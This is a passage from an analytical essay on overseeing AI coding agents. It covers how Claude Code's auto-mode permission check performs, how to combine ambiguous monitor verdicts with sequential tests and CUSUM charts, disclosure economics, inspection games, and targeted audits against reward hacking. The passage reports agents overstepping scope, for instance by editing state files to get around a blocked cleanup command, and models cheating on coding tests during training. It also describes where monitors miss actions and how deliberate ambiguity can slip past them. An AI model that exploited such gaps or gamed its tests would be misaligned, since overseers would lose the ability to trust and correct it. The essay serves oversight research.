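| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Auto mode's ambiguous cases are in effect the actions that the fast stage flags and the reasoning stage clears, and auto mode allows them. They make up 8.1% of ordinary commands and about 10.4% of real overreach, so their likelihood ratio is only about 1.3. In the running example, they would include about 8,100 innocent actions and one bad one a day. Even if each wrongful block cost only $1, blocking them all would be worthwhile only if a miss cost more than about $7,800. Clearing these actions therefore looks reasonable for everyday coding. The ratio is based on about five real cases, though, so it could easily be half or twice as large.

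A wrongful block costs fairly little in auto mode because the task continues. The agent is told why the action was blocked and instructed to find a safer approach without getting around the decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code brings in the user, or ends the session if no user is available. If a retry costs $1 instead of the $20 in the cost table, blocking all 2,000 innocent ambiguous actions costs $2,000 a day, which makes blocking the cheapest response. This assumes the agent doesn't achieve the same harmful result by another route.

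Anthropic has since made auto mode stricter and, according to its documentation, the default for interactive sessions on every plan. The check now blocks some actions, such as sending code or secrets to outsiders, even if the user asks for them. Users can also choose commands that won't run without their approval. After Anthropic gave the check more information about its surroundings, its miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, fell from 12% to 7%.

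Some of the evidence for these changes is weaker than it looks. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one company, Gusto, include a block, and takes this as a sign that the check is useful, but wrongful blocks alone could account for that figure. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 reviewed commands would include a wrongful block. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, which reduces interruptions but discourages one of the better responses to an unclear request.

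### Auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reports a test of Claude Code in which every request had unclear authorisation. The 128 requests were for routine operations, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old branches. The user's aim was always clear, but the request left open which targets were in scope, how much damage was possible or how risky the action was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared each with an answer key. Claude Code's auto mode let through 81% of the out-of-bounds actions (interval 74% to 87%).

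Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions were file edits inside the project, which skip the check. The miss rate was highest, at 93%, when the task was to clean up stored build files. If the usual command for this was unavailable, the agent often edited the files that recorded the system's state, which had the same effect. Auto mode treated these edits as low-risk because of the tool the agent used, regardless of what they did.

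The check did badly on the other 160 actions as well. It blocked 29.7% of the out-of-bounds ones and 31.9% of the permitted ones, so a block was no evidence of overreach (a likelihood ratio of 0.93). On Anthropic's own samples, the ratio was about 200.

Both sets of figures can be right because they describe different work. Anthropic's innocent examples were ordinary commands, most of them presumably easy to recognise as innocent. Its 52 examples of overreach came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excluded overreach that nobody noticed. In the April test, every request was deliberately unclear, and the answer key often depended on limits that the user hadn't stated. The researchers describe the difference as one of workload, not a contradiction. An operator should expect results closer to those of the April test wherever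 users give loose instructions about shared systems.

The April results also show that a rule counting unauthorised actions against the agent works only if the check detects that authorisation is missing. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its own data, the check had detected the danger but counted something the user had said as permission. For instance, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push. Anthropic had tried to fix this by changing the instructions, but had found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

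Yang and colleagues repeated the test in November with the same 128 requests and newer models. Claude Code's check missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%) and wrongly blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones (37%). These figures cover only actions that the check reviewed, so they should be compared with the 70.3% and 31.9% from April, not with the 81%. They are weak evidence of improvement. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 35% to 72%, and when the researchers resubmitted the same 24 actions, the check missed 10 of them on one occasion and 16 on another. None of the three products tested blocked a significantly different share of out-of-scope actions than of permitted ones.

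Restating the permitted scope helped far more than using newer models. It cut the miss rate of Claude Code's own check from 67% to 8% and its rate of wrongful blocks from 42% to 2%, which raised the likelihood ratio of a block from 0.8 to about 46. The same check can therefore be useless or quite reliable, depending on whether someone restates the scope, which the check cannot do itself.

Wu and colleagues instead replaced auto mode's check in Claude Code with Caper. On their tasks with hidden harm, the share ending in harm fell from 63% to 7%. Both versions used an OpenAI model as the judge, so the 63% doesn't measure the product that Anthropic ships. Running commands first would have done little for most of the April cases, because inspecting what a deletion removed doesn't show whether the user wanted it gone.

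## Decide when repeated ambiguity becomes suspicious

One ambiguous action is weak evidence against an agent, but several from the same agent could be strong evidence. Likelihood ratios multiply as long as the verdicts are independent, meaning that among innocent runs, and likewise among misbehaving ones, one verdict doesn't change the chances of the next. (A run is the series of actions an agent takes on one task.)

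Suppose for simplicity that each run is either entirely innocent or entirely misbehaviour, and that 1 run in 10,000 is misbehaviour. In the running example, each ambiguous verdict multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 15, and each pass multiplies them by about 0.1.

| Verdicts so far | Combined ratio | Probability of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| One ambiguous | 15 | 0.15% |
| Two ambiguous in a row | 225 | 2.2% |
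| Three ambiguous in a row | 3,375 | 25% |
| Three ambiguous, one pass between each | 35 | 0.35% |
| Three ambiguous, two passes between each | 0.37 | 0.004% |

An operator who counted only the ambiguous verdicts would treat the last three runs the same, even though the last one is less likely to be misbehaviour than a run nobody has looked at.

### Wald's sequential test

The operator also needs a rule for when the evidence is strong enough to act on. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) provides the standard one. After each verdict, the operator updates the combined ratio and compares it with two limits. The run counts as suspect if the ratio is at or above the upper limit, *A*, and as innocent if it is at or below the lower limit, *B*. The operator keeps watching if the ratio is between them.

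The limits follow from the error rates the operator will accept. Let α be the share of innocent runs that end up as suspect, and β the share of misbehaving runs that end up as innocent. Every sequence of verdicts that reaches the upper limit is at least *A* times as probable in a misbehaving run as in an innocent one. Adding up all such sequences gives 1 − β ≥ *A*α, so *A* can be at most (1 − β)/α. The same reasoning at the lower limit gives β ≤ *B*(1 − α). Wald's test uses the boundary values:

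*A* = (1 − β)/α and *B* = β/(1 − α)

The error rates are approximate because the ratio usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it.

With α = 0.1% and β = 5%, the limits are 950 and about 0.05. Two ambiguous verdicts in a row raise the ratio to 225, which is still between the limits, and a third raises it above the upper limit. If two passes follow each ambiguous verdict, the ratio falls below the lower limit at the sixth action, so the operator stops watching before there can be a third ambiguous verdict.

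No other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than Wald's. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, gives the example of checking whether an agent still succeeds 90% of the time or has slipped to 80%. A test with a fixed sample size needs about 109 trials, while Wald's test needs about 52 on average if the agent's success rate is still 90%.

However, the limits don't account for the base rate. If 1 run in 10,000 involves misbehaviour, about 91% of the runs that reach the upper limit in this example will be innocent. Misbehaviour becomes more likely than not only when the ratio passes 10,000, which takes four ambiguous verdicts in a row.

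The assumption that every action in a bad run is bad also matters a great deal. If a misbehaving agent instead misbehaves in 10% of its actions and otherwise does ordinary work, an ambiguous verdict has a ratio of only 2.4, and a pass has a ratio of 0.91. Three ambiguous verdicts and 47 passes in a 50-action run then have a combined ratio of about one sixth, which favours innocence. This is mainly because the monitor flagged nothing, when an agent with five bad actions would have drawn about three flags. The absence of flags is weaker evidence of innocence for kinds of misbehaviour that the monitor rarely flags.

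### Verdicts that share a cause

Multiplying verdicts that aren't independent can give a badly wrong answer. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) concerns Sally Clark, an Englishwoman convicted of murdering her two infants. A medical witness at her trial squared the estimated chance of one cot death in a family like hers, about 1 in 8,500, to get 1 in 73 million for two. The society called the calculation invalid because unknown genetic or environmental factors could make a second cot death much more likely after a first. It added that double murder may be even rarer than double cot death, and that what matters is how likely the deaths are under each explanation.

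A vague instruction has the same effect on a monitor. Suppose 4% of innocent tasks come with an instruction so loose that 40% of the agent's actions are ambiguous, while in all other innocent tasks only 0.42% are. The overall rate is still 2%. But the chance that an innocent run begins with three ambiguous verdicts is now about 0.26%, not the 0.0008% that multiplication gives. If the chance in a misbehaving run is still 2.7% (0.3 cubed), the true ratio for all three verdicts is about 10, not 3,375. Three ambiguous verdicts are then weaker evidence than one. (Misbehaving runs may also be unclear throughout, which would raise the ratio, so an operator has to measure both sides.)

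Asking several monitors about the same action runs into a similar problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families answer questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that *k* correlated ones are worth:

*k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Here *r* is the average correlation between the models' errors. It was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and the panel did no better than its best member. But the formula corrects likelihood ratios poorly. In the vague-instruction example, it counts three verdicts as 1.9, which gives a combined ratio of about 150, still far too high.

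A simpler correction is to record why each verdict was ambiguous and count each cause once. If 40 deletions are all unclear because the user wrote "old branches", the operator counts one ambiguous verdict instead of 40.

Operators with enough labelled runs can instead estimate the ratio for the whole sequence. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) did this to predict whether an agent would fail its task. After each step, a small classifier estimates the probability of failure from all the scores so far. Dividing the odds of failure this implies by the odds of failure in the training data gives a likelihood ratio that allows for dependence between scores. If the ratio were exact, an operator could flag any run whose ratio ever reached 1/α and would wrongly flag at most a share α of the good runs, however long they lasted. This is because the ratio averages 1 across good runs,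 so at most 1 in 100 of them can ever reach 100.

Because the ratios are estimates, Sadhuka and colleagues set the limit from the highest values reached in runs known to be good. On one question-answering dataset, with a target of at most 40% false alarms, their method caught 78% of failing runs and wrongly flagged 31% of good ones. Applying the same target to the raw scores caught 84% but wrongly flagged 60%. A few hundred labelled runs were enough, but failure is common in such tests, and an operator looking for rare misbehaviour may never collect as many bad runs.

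Combining verdicts isn't always better than a simpler rule. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with a single calibrated threshold on the latest score. The threshold caught roughly as many bad outputs and raised alarms earlier. In both studies, the scoring model read everything up to the current step, so its latest score may already have reflected most of the evidence. Combining verdicts should help more when the monitor judges each action by itself.

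A monitor of that kind will miss some misbehaviour. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) studied attacks made up entirely of legitimate-looking steps. The best single-step signal ranked a bad step above a harmless one only 73% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When models instead scored whole runs on whether the agent had kept to its role, its goal and the available evidence, their scores ranked bad runs above harmless ones 97% to 99% of the time. Where the problem lies in how the steps fit together, showing the monitor the earlier steps will probably help more than multiplying verdicts on separate steps.

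### A system that counts suspicious verdicts

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, built a monitor that counts verdicts. Fixed rules first select the actions worth checking, such as sending data out after reading something sensitive. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then reads the agent's recent history and classifies the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. After one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones, the system flags the run, blocks the pending action and terminates the agent.

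The researchers tested it on recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks. They kept only runs that a rule-based checker and an AI judge both called safe, or both called unsafe, and dropped those in which the agent had tried to do something unsafe without completing it. That probably removed many of the ambiguous runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had also refined the selection rules and its own auditing instructions beforehand, on other tasks. The results on the test runs were:

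| | Unsafe runs flagged (of 81) | Safe runs flagged (of 68) | Checks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action audited | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 |
| Selected actions audited | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 |

Auditing every action caught ten unsafe runs that the selective system missed. In five of them, the rules had not selected the decisive action for audit. Two of those actions were browser clicks, which the log recorded by element number, so the rules had no information about what the agent had clicked. In the other five, the auditor reviewed the relevant actions, but its verdicts were too mild or too few to reach the limit.

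The evidence for flagging a run after three suspicious verdicts is mixed. Compared with flagging on malicious verdicts alone, this rule added eight detections and one false positive on the test runs. On 74 separate validation runs, it added two detections and five false positives, because some harmless runs repeatedly drew suspicious verdicts. A flag based only on the count therefore had a likelihood ratio of 6.7 on the test runs and 0.32 on the validation runs. Both samples are too small to rule out a true ratio of 1.

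The 72.8% detection rate also includes 14 runs, of the 59 detected, that were flagged only because the model's provider refused the audit request, which the system treats as a detection. Without those refusals, the rate could be as low as 55.6%. If the running example's 100,000 daily actions came in 50-action runs, a false positive rate of 5.9% would mean terminating about 118 innocent runs a day, which is a severe response to three verdicts of "suspicious".

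### Why a fixed count fails on long tasks

The runs in that test were short, with about eight checks each even when the auditor saw every action. Many agent runs are much longer. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports averages of 28 and 33 steps on two coding benchmarks, and some runs reached 200. The runs in *LongRCA Bench* (2026) average 156 recorded steps.

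If 2% of innocent actions are ambiguous, independently of one another, the chance of three or more in an innocent run rises steeply with its length:

| Actions in the run | Innocent runs with three or more | Count that keeps false positives below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.04% | 3 |
| 30 | 2.2% | 4 |
| 50 | 7.8% | 5 |
| 200 | 76% | 10 |

If each run had 200 actions, the deployment would have 500 runs a day, and a limit of three would flag about 380 innocent ones. Agents on long tasks would look guilty mainly because of the length of their tasks.

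Flagging a run for a single bad step has the same weakness. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), models checked reasoning one step at a time, and one flagged step was enough to flag the whole piece of reasoning. The share of sound reasoning wrongly flagged ranged from 3% for Claude Fable 5 to 82% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

### Rates, windows and change detection

An operator can allow for length by using the rate of ambiguous verdicts over the whole run, by counting them within a recent window, or by testing for a change in the rate. These remedies catch different patterns. The table applies them to three invented 200-action runs:

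| Rule | Four ambiguous, evenly spread | Five in the last 20 actions, none before | Twelve, evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in the whole run | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| More than 5% of the finished run | No flag | No flag | Flag |
| Three in any 20 actions | No flag | Flag | No flag |
| Change detection | No flag | Flag | No flag |

Four ambiguous actions in 200 is exactly the normal rate. The other two runs are both unusual. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 innocent runs would have twelve or more ambiguous actions, and five in a given stretch of 20 is rarer still. Checking only the whole-run rate would miss the late burst, because 180 clean actions dilute it. A 20-action window would catch the burst but miss a steady, moderate rise, and checking many windows creates more chances for a false alarm. Only 0.7% of innocent 20-action stretches contain three or more ambiguous verdicts, but an operator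 who checks ten separate stretches would find at least one like that in about 7% of innocent 200-action runs, and in more if the window slides.

The usual method for detecting a change is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. *Debate* (Steiner and Woodall, 2016) explains how to use it to monitor death rates among surgeons' patients. Each result adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to a running total, which can never fall below zero. To detect a rise in the rate of ambiguous verdicts from 2% to 20%, an oversight system would add 2.3 (the logarithm of 10) for each ambiguous verdict and subtract 0.2 for any other. If verdicts are independent, raising an alarm when the total reaches 8 produces, on average, at most one false alarm per 3,000 innocent actions, or about 34 a day in the running example.

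The floor at zero stops an agent from building up credit. Wald's test would have cleared the agent with the late burst long before the burst began. Steiner and Woodall simulated surgeons who had a normal record and then six deaths in a row. An older chart without the floor signalled for 32% of them, and the CUSUM signalled for all. But the operator has to decide what size of change to look for. With the scores above, the total tends to fall back to zero unless more than about 8% of actions are ambiguous, so it makes sense to check the whole-run rate as well.

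The window for counting repeated ambiguity should be measured in actions rather than minutes. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) warns that monitors whose memory decays with elapsed time go wrong when agents act at different speeds, while a CUSUM (cumulative sum), which updates once per action, doesn't have this problem.

None of these remedies can handle a shared cause on its own. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a sequential test that controls false alarms even when events are not independent, provided the chance of each event, given what came before, never exceeds a stated cap. If a vague instruction makes 40% of actions ambiguous, a cap of 2% no longer holds, and raising it to 40% would leave the test almost unable to detect the changes discussed here.

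An alarm can justify an investigation but cannot establish wrongdoing, as the case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered more than 200 patients, illustrates. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, describe CUSUM charts of patient deaths for 1,009 doctors between 1993 and 1999. Twelve doctors crossed the alarm threshold, including Shipman. The other eleven had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures. Spiegelhalter and Best recommend using such charts only for screening, followed by a cautious investigation in stages.

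For an AI agent, that investigation should start with what the ambiguous actions have in common, such as the same instruction, unfamiliar tool or missing record. The monitor may also have changed. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using a CUSUM chart to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge. When the chart signals, the judge and the mix of cases should be reviewed along with the system being judged. If many unrelated agents' actions become ambiguous on the same day, an update to the monitor is a more likely explanation than simultaneous misbehaviour.

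## Allow for parties who choose to be unclear

The calculations so far treat the share of misbehaviour that looks ambiguous as fixed, at 30% in the running example. But wrongdoers who know that unclear actions pass may choose to be unclear, like the driver with the veiled bribe. An innocent party usually has a reason to be clear, so anyone who could have been clear and wasn't may seem to have something to hide.

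### How silence comes to mean bad news

Economists call a precise version of this argument the unravelling result, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. In a simple example, contractors do good, fair or poor work, worth $300, $200 or $100 to a buyer, and there are equal numbers of each. A contractor knows the quality of its work and can either prove it for free or stay silent, but can't fake the proof. The buyer pays what the work is worth on average, given what the contractor has shown.

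1. If nobody proves anything, the buyer pays everyone $200. Good contractors can get $300 by proving their quality, so they do.
2. The silent contractors are now all fair or poor, so the buyer pays $150 for silence. Fair contractors can get $200 with proof, so they provide it too.
3. Only poor contractors are still silent, and the buyer pays them $100.

The buyer ends up knowing every contractor's quality and can treat silence as an admission of low quality. The buyer doesn't have to distrust silent contractors from the start, because the better ones have their own reasons to speak up.

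The same reasoning applies to vague claims. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) explains that a fully rational listener assumes a vague message comes from the worst party who could truthfully send it. A contractor who promises work that is "fair or better" therefore gets the price of fair work. The paper also lists cases where silence was a bad sign. Makers of salad dressing tended not to volunteer the fat content when it was high, and film studios avoided showing weak films to critics before release.

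For a monitor, the proof might be a log or a short explanation. If every innocent agent could show without effort or drawback that it had stayed within bounds, all of them would. Only misbehaviour would then produce an ambiguous verdict, so the verdict's likelihood ratio would be infinite.

### Where the argument fails

Proof usually costs something. If it costs $60, good contractors still provide it, because the $240 they have left is more than the $200 they would get if everyone stayed silent. Buyers then pay silent contractors only $150. Fair contractors would have $140 left after paying for proof, so they stay silent, and half the silent contractors are doing fair work. However, if buyers had assumed from the start that silence meant poor work, they would have offered silent contractors $100. Fair contractors would then have paid for proof, leaving only poor contractors silent and making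 the assumption true. A rule that treats silence as a bad sign can become accurate in this way, at the expense of innocent parties.

Some parties stay silent because they have no evidence to show. Suppose again that proof is free, but half the contractors of each kind have lost their records. Good and fair contractors who still have records use them. The silent group consists of everyone without records and the poor contractors who kept theirs. Half of this group does poor work, compared with a third of all contractors, so silence doubles the odds of poor work (a likelihood ratio of 2). In general, if all wrongdoers stay silent and a share *n* of innocent parties do too, the ratio is 1/*n*.

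This is a serious problem for agent monitoring, because an agent can't prove that it kept to limits the user never stated. Most of the out-of-scope actions that Yang and colleagues collected involved limits of that kind. Deversi and colleagues similarly argue that a regulator may find it too difficult to tell whether a firm withheld information or never had it. They think vague statements are easier to deal with, because the regulator can at least see what the firm said.

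The argument also requires observers to draw the right conclusion from silence. A naive buyer who learns nothing from silence keeps paying silent contractors $200, so a poor contractor gets twice what the work is worth. Experiments are needed to find out how many observers are naive.

### Experiments on silence, vagueness and complexity

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the basic argument with a simple game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on what they expected receivers to conclude, and their expectations were right on average. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

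Deversi and colleagues compared silence with vagueness. They assigned 158 people in Munich to be senders or receivers for 15 rounds. In each round, the computer gave the sender a whole number from 0 to 5, with each equally likely. The sender earned more if the receiver guessed high, and the receiver earned more for guessing accurately. In one version, the sender could state the exact number or stay silent. In the other, the sender could also give any range that included the number. Both players learned the number and the guess after each round.

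Senders used these options much as the theory predicts when some receivers are naive. In the exact-number version, they almost never revealed a 0 or 1, but revealed a 2 about 40% of the time and higher numbers more than 80% of the time. When they could give ranges, senders with a 2 most often said "2 to 5", and senders with a 3 said "3 to 5".

*Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) reports a related experiment in which senders couldn't stay silent. The 294 participants played 30 rounds, switching between the roles of sender and receiver. The sender had to report a number from 1 to 10 truthfully, but could have the computer break it into as many as 20 positive and negative numbers. The receiver then had 60 seconds to add them up and guess the original number. Senders with a 1 or a 2 used at least 15 numbers more than 72% of the time, while senders with a 9 or a 10 used five or fewer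 about as often.

The table puts the results on one scale, where 0 is the worst number the receiver could not rule out from the message alone and 1 is the best. (For complex reports, 0 stands for a 1 and 1 for a 10, as if the receiver hadn't done the sum.)

| What the receiver got | Average true position | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Silence, when senders could state only exact numbers | 0.25 | 0.33 |
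| A range or silence, when senders could give ranges | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| A report of 15 to 20 numbers | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Receivers were too trusting in all three cases, but a receiver who always assumed the worst would have guessed 0. That guess would have been about three times as far from the truth as the average guess for silence, about five times as far for complex reports, and about equally far for ranges. So the experiments show that people should be more suspicious of unclear messages than they are, but they don't support treating every unclear message as the worst possible news.

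Receivers also differed in ways the average doesn't show. Deversi and colleagues classed 57% as sophisticated because these receivers rarely guessed the midpoint of the range a message left open. The others often guessed the midpoint, as if senders had chosen the range without any motive.

Receivers in the complexity experiment trusted highly complex reports too much, even though their stated beliefs about senders were too suspicious. After the game, Jin and colleagues asked participants how senders had used complexity. Their answers implied that the average number behind a highly complex report was about 2.5. The true average was 3.7, but receivers had guessed 4.2 on average. One likely reason is that they were overconfident in their arithmetic. When 160 participants took a test of four such sums, 34% got all four right, while 42% thought they had. Receivers who trust a wrong sum give too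 little weight to the sender's choice to make it hard. The journal version of *Complex Disclosure* leaves open whether overconfidence or naivety about senders caused the errors.

Reminding reviewers that complicated cases are suspicious may not help much, because these participants already knew that and most of them tried to do the sums. Checking the sum by machine would probably have helped them more. Reminders could also make reviewers too suspicious. When senders used complex reports for high numbers, receivers guessed about 0.9 too low on average, so senders were already at a disadvantage when they were unclear about good news.

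Receivers improve with feedback, but slowly. In the version with ranges, the average guess fell from 0.32 in the first five rounds to 0.19 in the last five, and receivers were still overestimating. Complex reports stayed profitable for senders with low and middling numbers in the second half of that experiment. Someone who reviews agent actions may never learn whether a decision was right, in which case they can't improve this way.

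Complexity can also deter readers who understand the motive behind it. The University of South Florida's *Complex disclosures can backfire, even for sophisticated investors* (2026) reports on a study that found investors may rationally ignore complicated disclosures. An overloaded reviewer has a similar reason to skip a long, complicated record.

These experiments all left out the main innocent causes of ambiguity, since every sender knew the number and could state it clearly for free. Bad numbers were also as common as good ones. In a deployment where 1 action in 10,000 is misbehaviour and users often give vague instructions, a reviewer who trusts most unclear actions may have about the right level of trust.

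### How much deliberate ambiguity changes the odds

Suppose wrongdoers in the running example learn to be unclear, so that the monitor rates 90% of misbehaviour as ambiguous instead of 30%. The likelihood ratio of an ambiguous verdict triples, from 15 to 45. But only nine of the 2,009 ambiguous cases are misbehaviour, so the share rises from 0.15% to about 0.45%. Even if wrongdoers made every bad action ambiguous, the ratio would reach only 50 and the share about 0.5%, because 2% of innocent actions are ambiguous whatever the wrongdoers do.

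What would change the picture is fewer innocent ambiguous actions:

| Innocent actions that are ambiguous | Share of ambiguous cases that is misbehaviour, if 30% of misbehaviour is ambiguous | The same, if 90% is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (2,000 a day) | 0.15% | 0.45% |
| 0.2% (200 a day) | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| 0.02% (20 a day) | 13% | 31% |

In the unravelling argument, the remaining ambiguous cases become more suspicious as innocent parties make themselves clear, which corresponds to moving down this table. An operator who wants to rely on the argument should therefore find out how often innocent parties are still unclear after getting an easy way to explain themselves. If they are still unclear in 2% of actions, the fact that wrongdoers are deliberately ambiguous doesn't justify accusing anyone.

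It does justify stronger precautions. With the costs assumed earlier, letting all ambiguous actions through now costs $90,000 a day instead of $30,000. Blocking them all still costs $40,000, so it is now cheaper than allowing them. Running a reversible version is still cheapest, at $19,000.

Leniency might also attract more wrongdoers. If misbehaviour became ten times as common and 90% of it was ambiguous, about 4.3% of ambiguous cases would be misbehaviour. That would justify many more precautions, but nearly all ambiguous cases would still be innocent.

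An operator could easily miss the original shift. The daily number of ambiguous actions would rise from 2,003 to 2,009, while chance could easily move it by 40 or 50. To detect the shift, the operator would need another source of information, such as checks on a random sample or damage discovered later.

### Why random checks can deter

If the monitor becomes strict about unclear actions, wrongdoers also have more reason to choose misbehaviour that looks clearly innocent. A rule that discourages both unclear and innocent-looking misbehaviour has to cover actions that pass the monitor.

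Game theorists have studied this kind of problem since the 1960s, starting with arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field, which also covers financial auditing and environmental surveillance. The field's models combine the statistics of detecting a violation with the incentives of the party under inspection.

In the simplest game, a party chooses whether to misbehave and an inspector chooses whether to check. Complying earns the party nothing extra. Misbehaving earns a gain *g* if the inspector doesn't check, and costs a penalty *s* if the inspector does. If the inspector checks a share *q* of cases at random, misbehaving earns on average

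(1 − *q*)*g* − *qs*

This is negative, so that misbehaving doesn't pay, if

*q* > *g* ÷ (*g* + *s*)

If a party gains $100 by breaking the rules and the penalty is $20,000, the inspector needs to check only about 0.5% of cases to deter it. *Timely inspection and deterrence* likewise treats a party as deterred only when it expects to gain less from breaking the rules than from keeping them.

The inspector does much better by announcing in advance how often it will check. Suppose a check costs $5 and prevents $10,000 of harm if it finds misbehaviour. Without an announcement, the only stable outcome is that both sides act unpredictably. If everyone complied, the inspector would save money by not checking, and if the inspector never checked, parties would gain by misbehaving. In the stable outcome, the inspector checks 0.5% of cases, and 1 case in 2,000 is misbehaviour, so a $5 check prevents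 $5 of harm on average. The inspector then loses about $5 per case, nearly all of it from unchecked misbehaviour. Raising the penalty lets the inspector check less often but doesn't reduce the misbehaviour.

If the inspector instead commits publicly to checking slightly more than 0.5% of cases, misbehaviour is no longer worthwhile. The only remaining cost is the checks, about 2.5 cents per case. The promise is hard to keep because checks that deter misbehaviour find nothing, so they look like a waste of money. An operator could make the commitment more credible by having a program draw the cases and by publishing how many of them people reviewed.

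Reviewers who make mistakes have to check more actions. If they miss 30% of misbehaviour, the threshold in this example rises to 0.71%, or about 710 of the day's 100,000 actions. Checking these at five minutes each would take seven or eight reviewers, compared with 21 to check every ambiguous action.

The checks have to cover passed actions as well as ambiguous ones. If the operator used all 710 checks on the ambiguous band, reviewers would see more than a third of it, and a wrongdoer who misbehaved in an unclear way would lose about $4,900 on average. But misbehaviour that passed would still earn the full $100, so wrongdoers who could manage that would do it, and strictness about ambiguity would achieve little. Checking 0.71% of everything makes both options unprofitable. The operator can still take extra precautions with ambiguous actions.

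Random selection also avoids presuming guilt. Innocent and guilty parties are equally likely to be checked, so being selected has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives nobody a reason to think less of the party selected. That isn't true of a system that investigates people because they were hard to understand.

If reviewers make 710 checks a day and wrongly blame 5% of the innocent parties they check, about 36 innocent parties would pay a $20,000 penalty every day. *Inspector Leadership* notes that both sides want to avoid false alarms, and that the party under inspection behaves legally in the vast majority of cases. The penalties that make a low checking rate sufficient are therefore safe only if an adverse check leads to a proper investigation and the penalty applies only to misbehaviour that the investigation confirms.

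Deterrence also works only on those who respond to penalties. An operator can't fine an AI model, though a user, an employee or a software supplier may have something to lose. Announced checks won't prevent honest mistakes or an agent's misreading of a vague request, which seem to cause most of the overreach that researchers have recorded. The checks also won't find much, since a random sample of 710 actions would contain a bad one only about once in two weeks.

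### Spending a limited audit budget where cheating pays

An AI model can respond to penalties during training. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to apply such penalties with a limited number of audits. Developers often train models on coding problems by rewarding any answer that passes an automatic test. Models learn to cheat, for instance by replacing the test with their own. A stronger test can detect this, but running it on every answer may cost too much.

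The training method in the study has a model write a group of answers to each problem, then reinforces those that score better than the rest of the group. A cheating answer therefore gains most when few others pass. In a group of 16 answers that each either pass or fail, a passing answer's boost is 3.75 if it is the only one, 0.97 if eight pass and zero if all 16 do. Li and colleagues audited the groups with the fewest passing answers first, until they had checked a fixed share of all the passing answers. As an alternative, they audited groups in random order, with the same penalty and share.

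At the start of training, the model cheated in about a quarter of its answers to LeetCode programming problems. The researchers audited a third of passing answers and repeated each run three times. With targeted audits, cheating fell to nearly zero within about ten training steps. With random audits, it rose to between 36% and 52% by the last ten of 40 steps, close to the 53% with no audits. Targeted audits also needed about half as many checks, because the number of checks allowed was a share of passing answers, and fewer answers passed once the cheating stopped.

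This looks like bad news for random audits, but the inspection game largely accounts for it. A passing answer earned 3.5, a failing one 0.5 and a cheating one −2.5 if the audit caught it. Compared with failing honestly, cheating gained 3 points or lost 3. The formula then requires auditing half of passing answers at random, and the researchers audited a third. Applying the same calculation to two sets of runs on Countdown-Code, a set of arithmetic puzzles, gives:

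| Random audits | Reward if caught | Share audited | Share the formula requires | Cheating in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode, whole groups | −2.5 | 33% | 50% | 36–52% |
| Countdown-Code, whole groups | −0.8 | 28% | 50% | 50% |
| Countdown-Code, single answers | −5.94 | 28% | 14% | Under 1% |

Random audits worked when the penalty was large enough for the share audited, but the resulting models were 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new puzzles than those trained with targeted audits. The formula is only a rough guide to training. When the researchers rescaled the rewards within each group, which limits the effect of any one large penalty, the audits in the last row left cheating in 19% of answers.

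The penalty also mattered for targeted audits. When a caught answer just received the score of a failing one, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes left cheating at 46%, no better than auditing eight random groups (42%). With the larger penalty, auditing the same number of low-pass groups nearly eliminated cheating. A heavier penalty couldn't fully make up for auditing very few answers. Targeted audits of 20% of passing answers worked, while audits of 10% left cheating at 40–45%. Raising the penalty to −11.5 with 10% audits reduced cheating at first, but it rose again to 45% as training continued.

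Li and colleagues used small models in two environments, with short training runs that began after cheating had already appeared. They also assumed that the stronger test was reliable. If it had blind spots, training against it would push the model towards them.

The principle of auditing where cheating pays follows from the inspection game too, because the required rate rises with the gain. Suppose 1,000 of the day's actions could each earn a wrongdoer $1,000, and the other 99,000 could earn $10. With a $20,000 penalty and reviewers who miss 30% of misbehaviour, the operator needs these rates:

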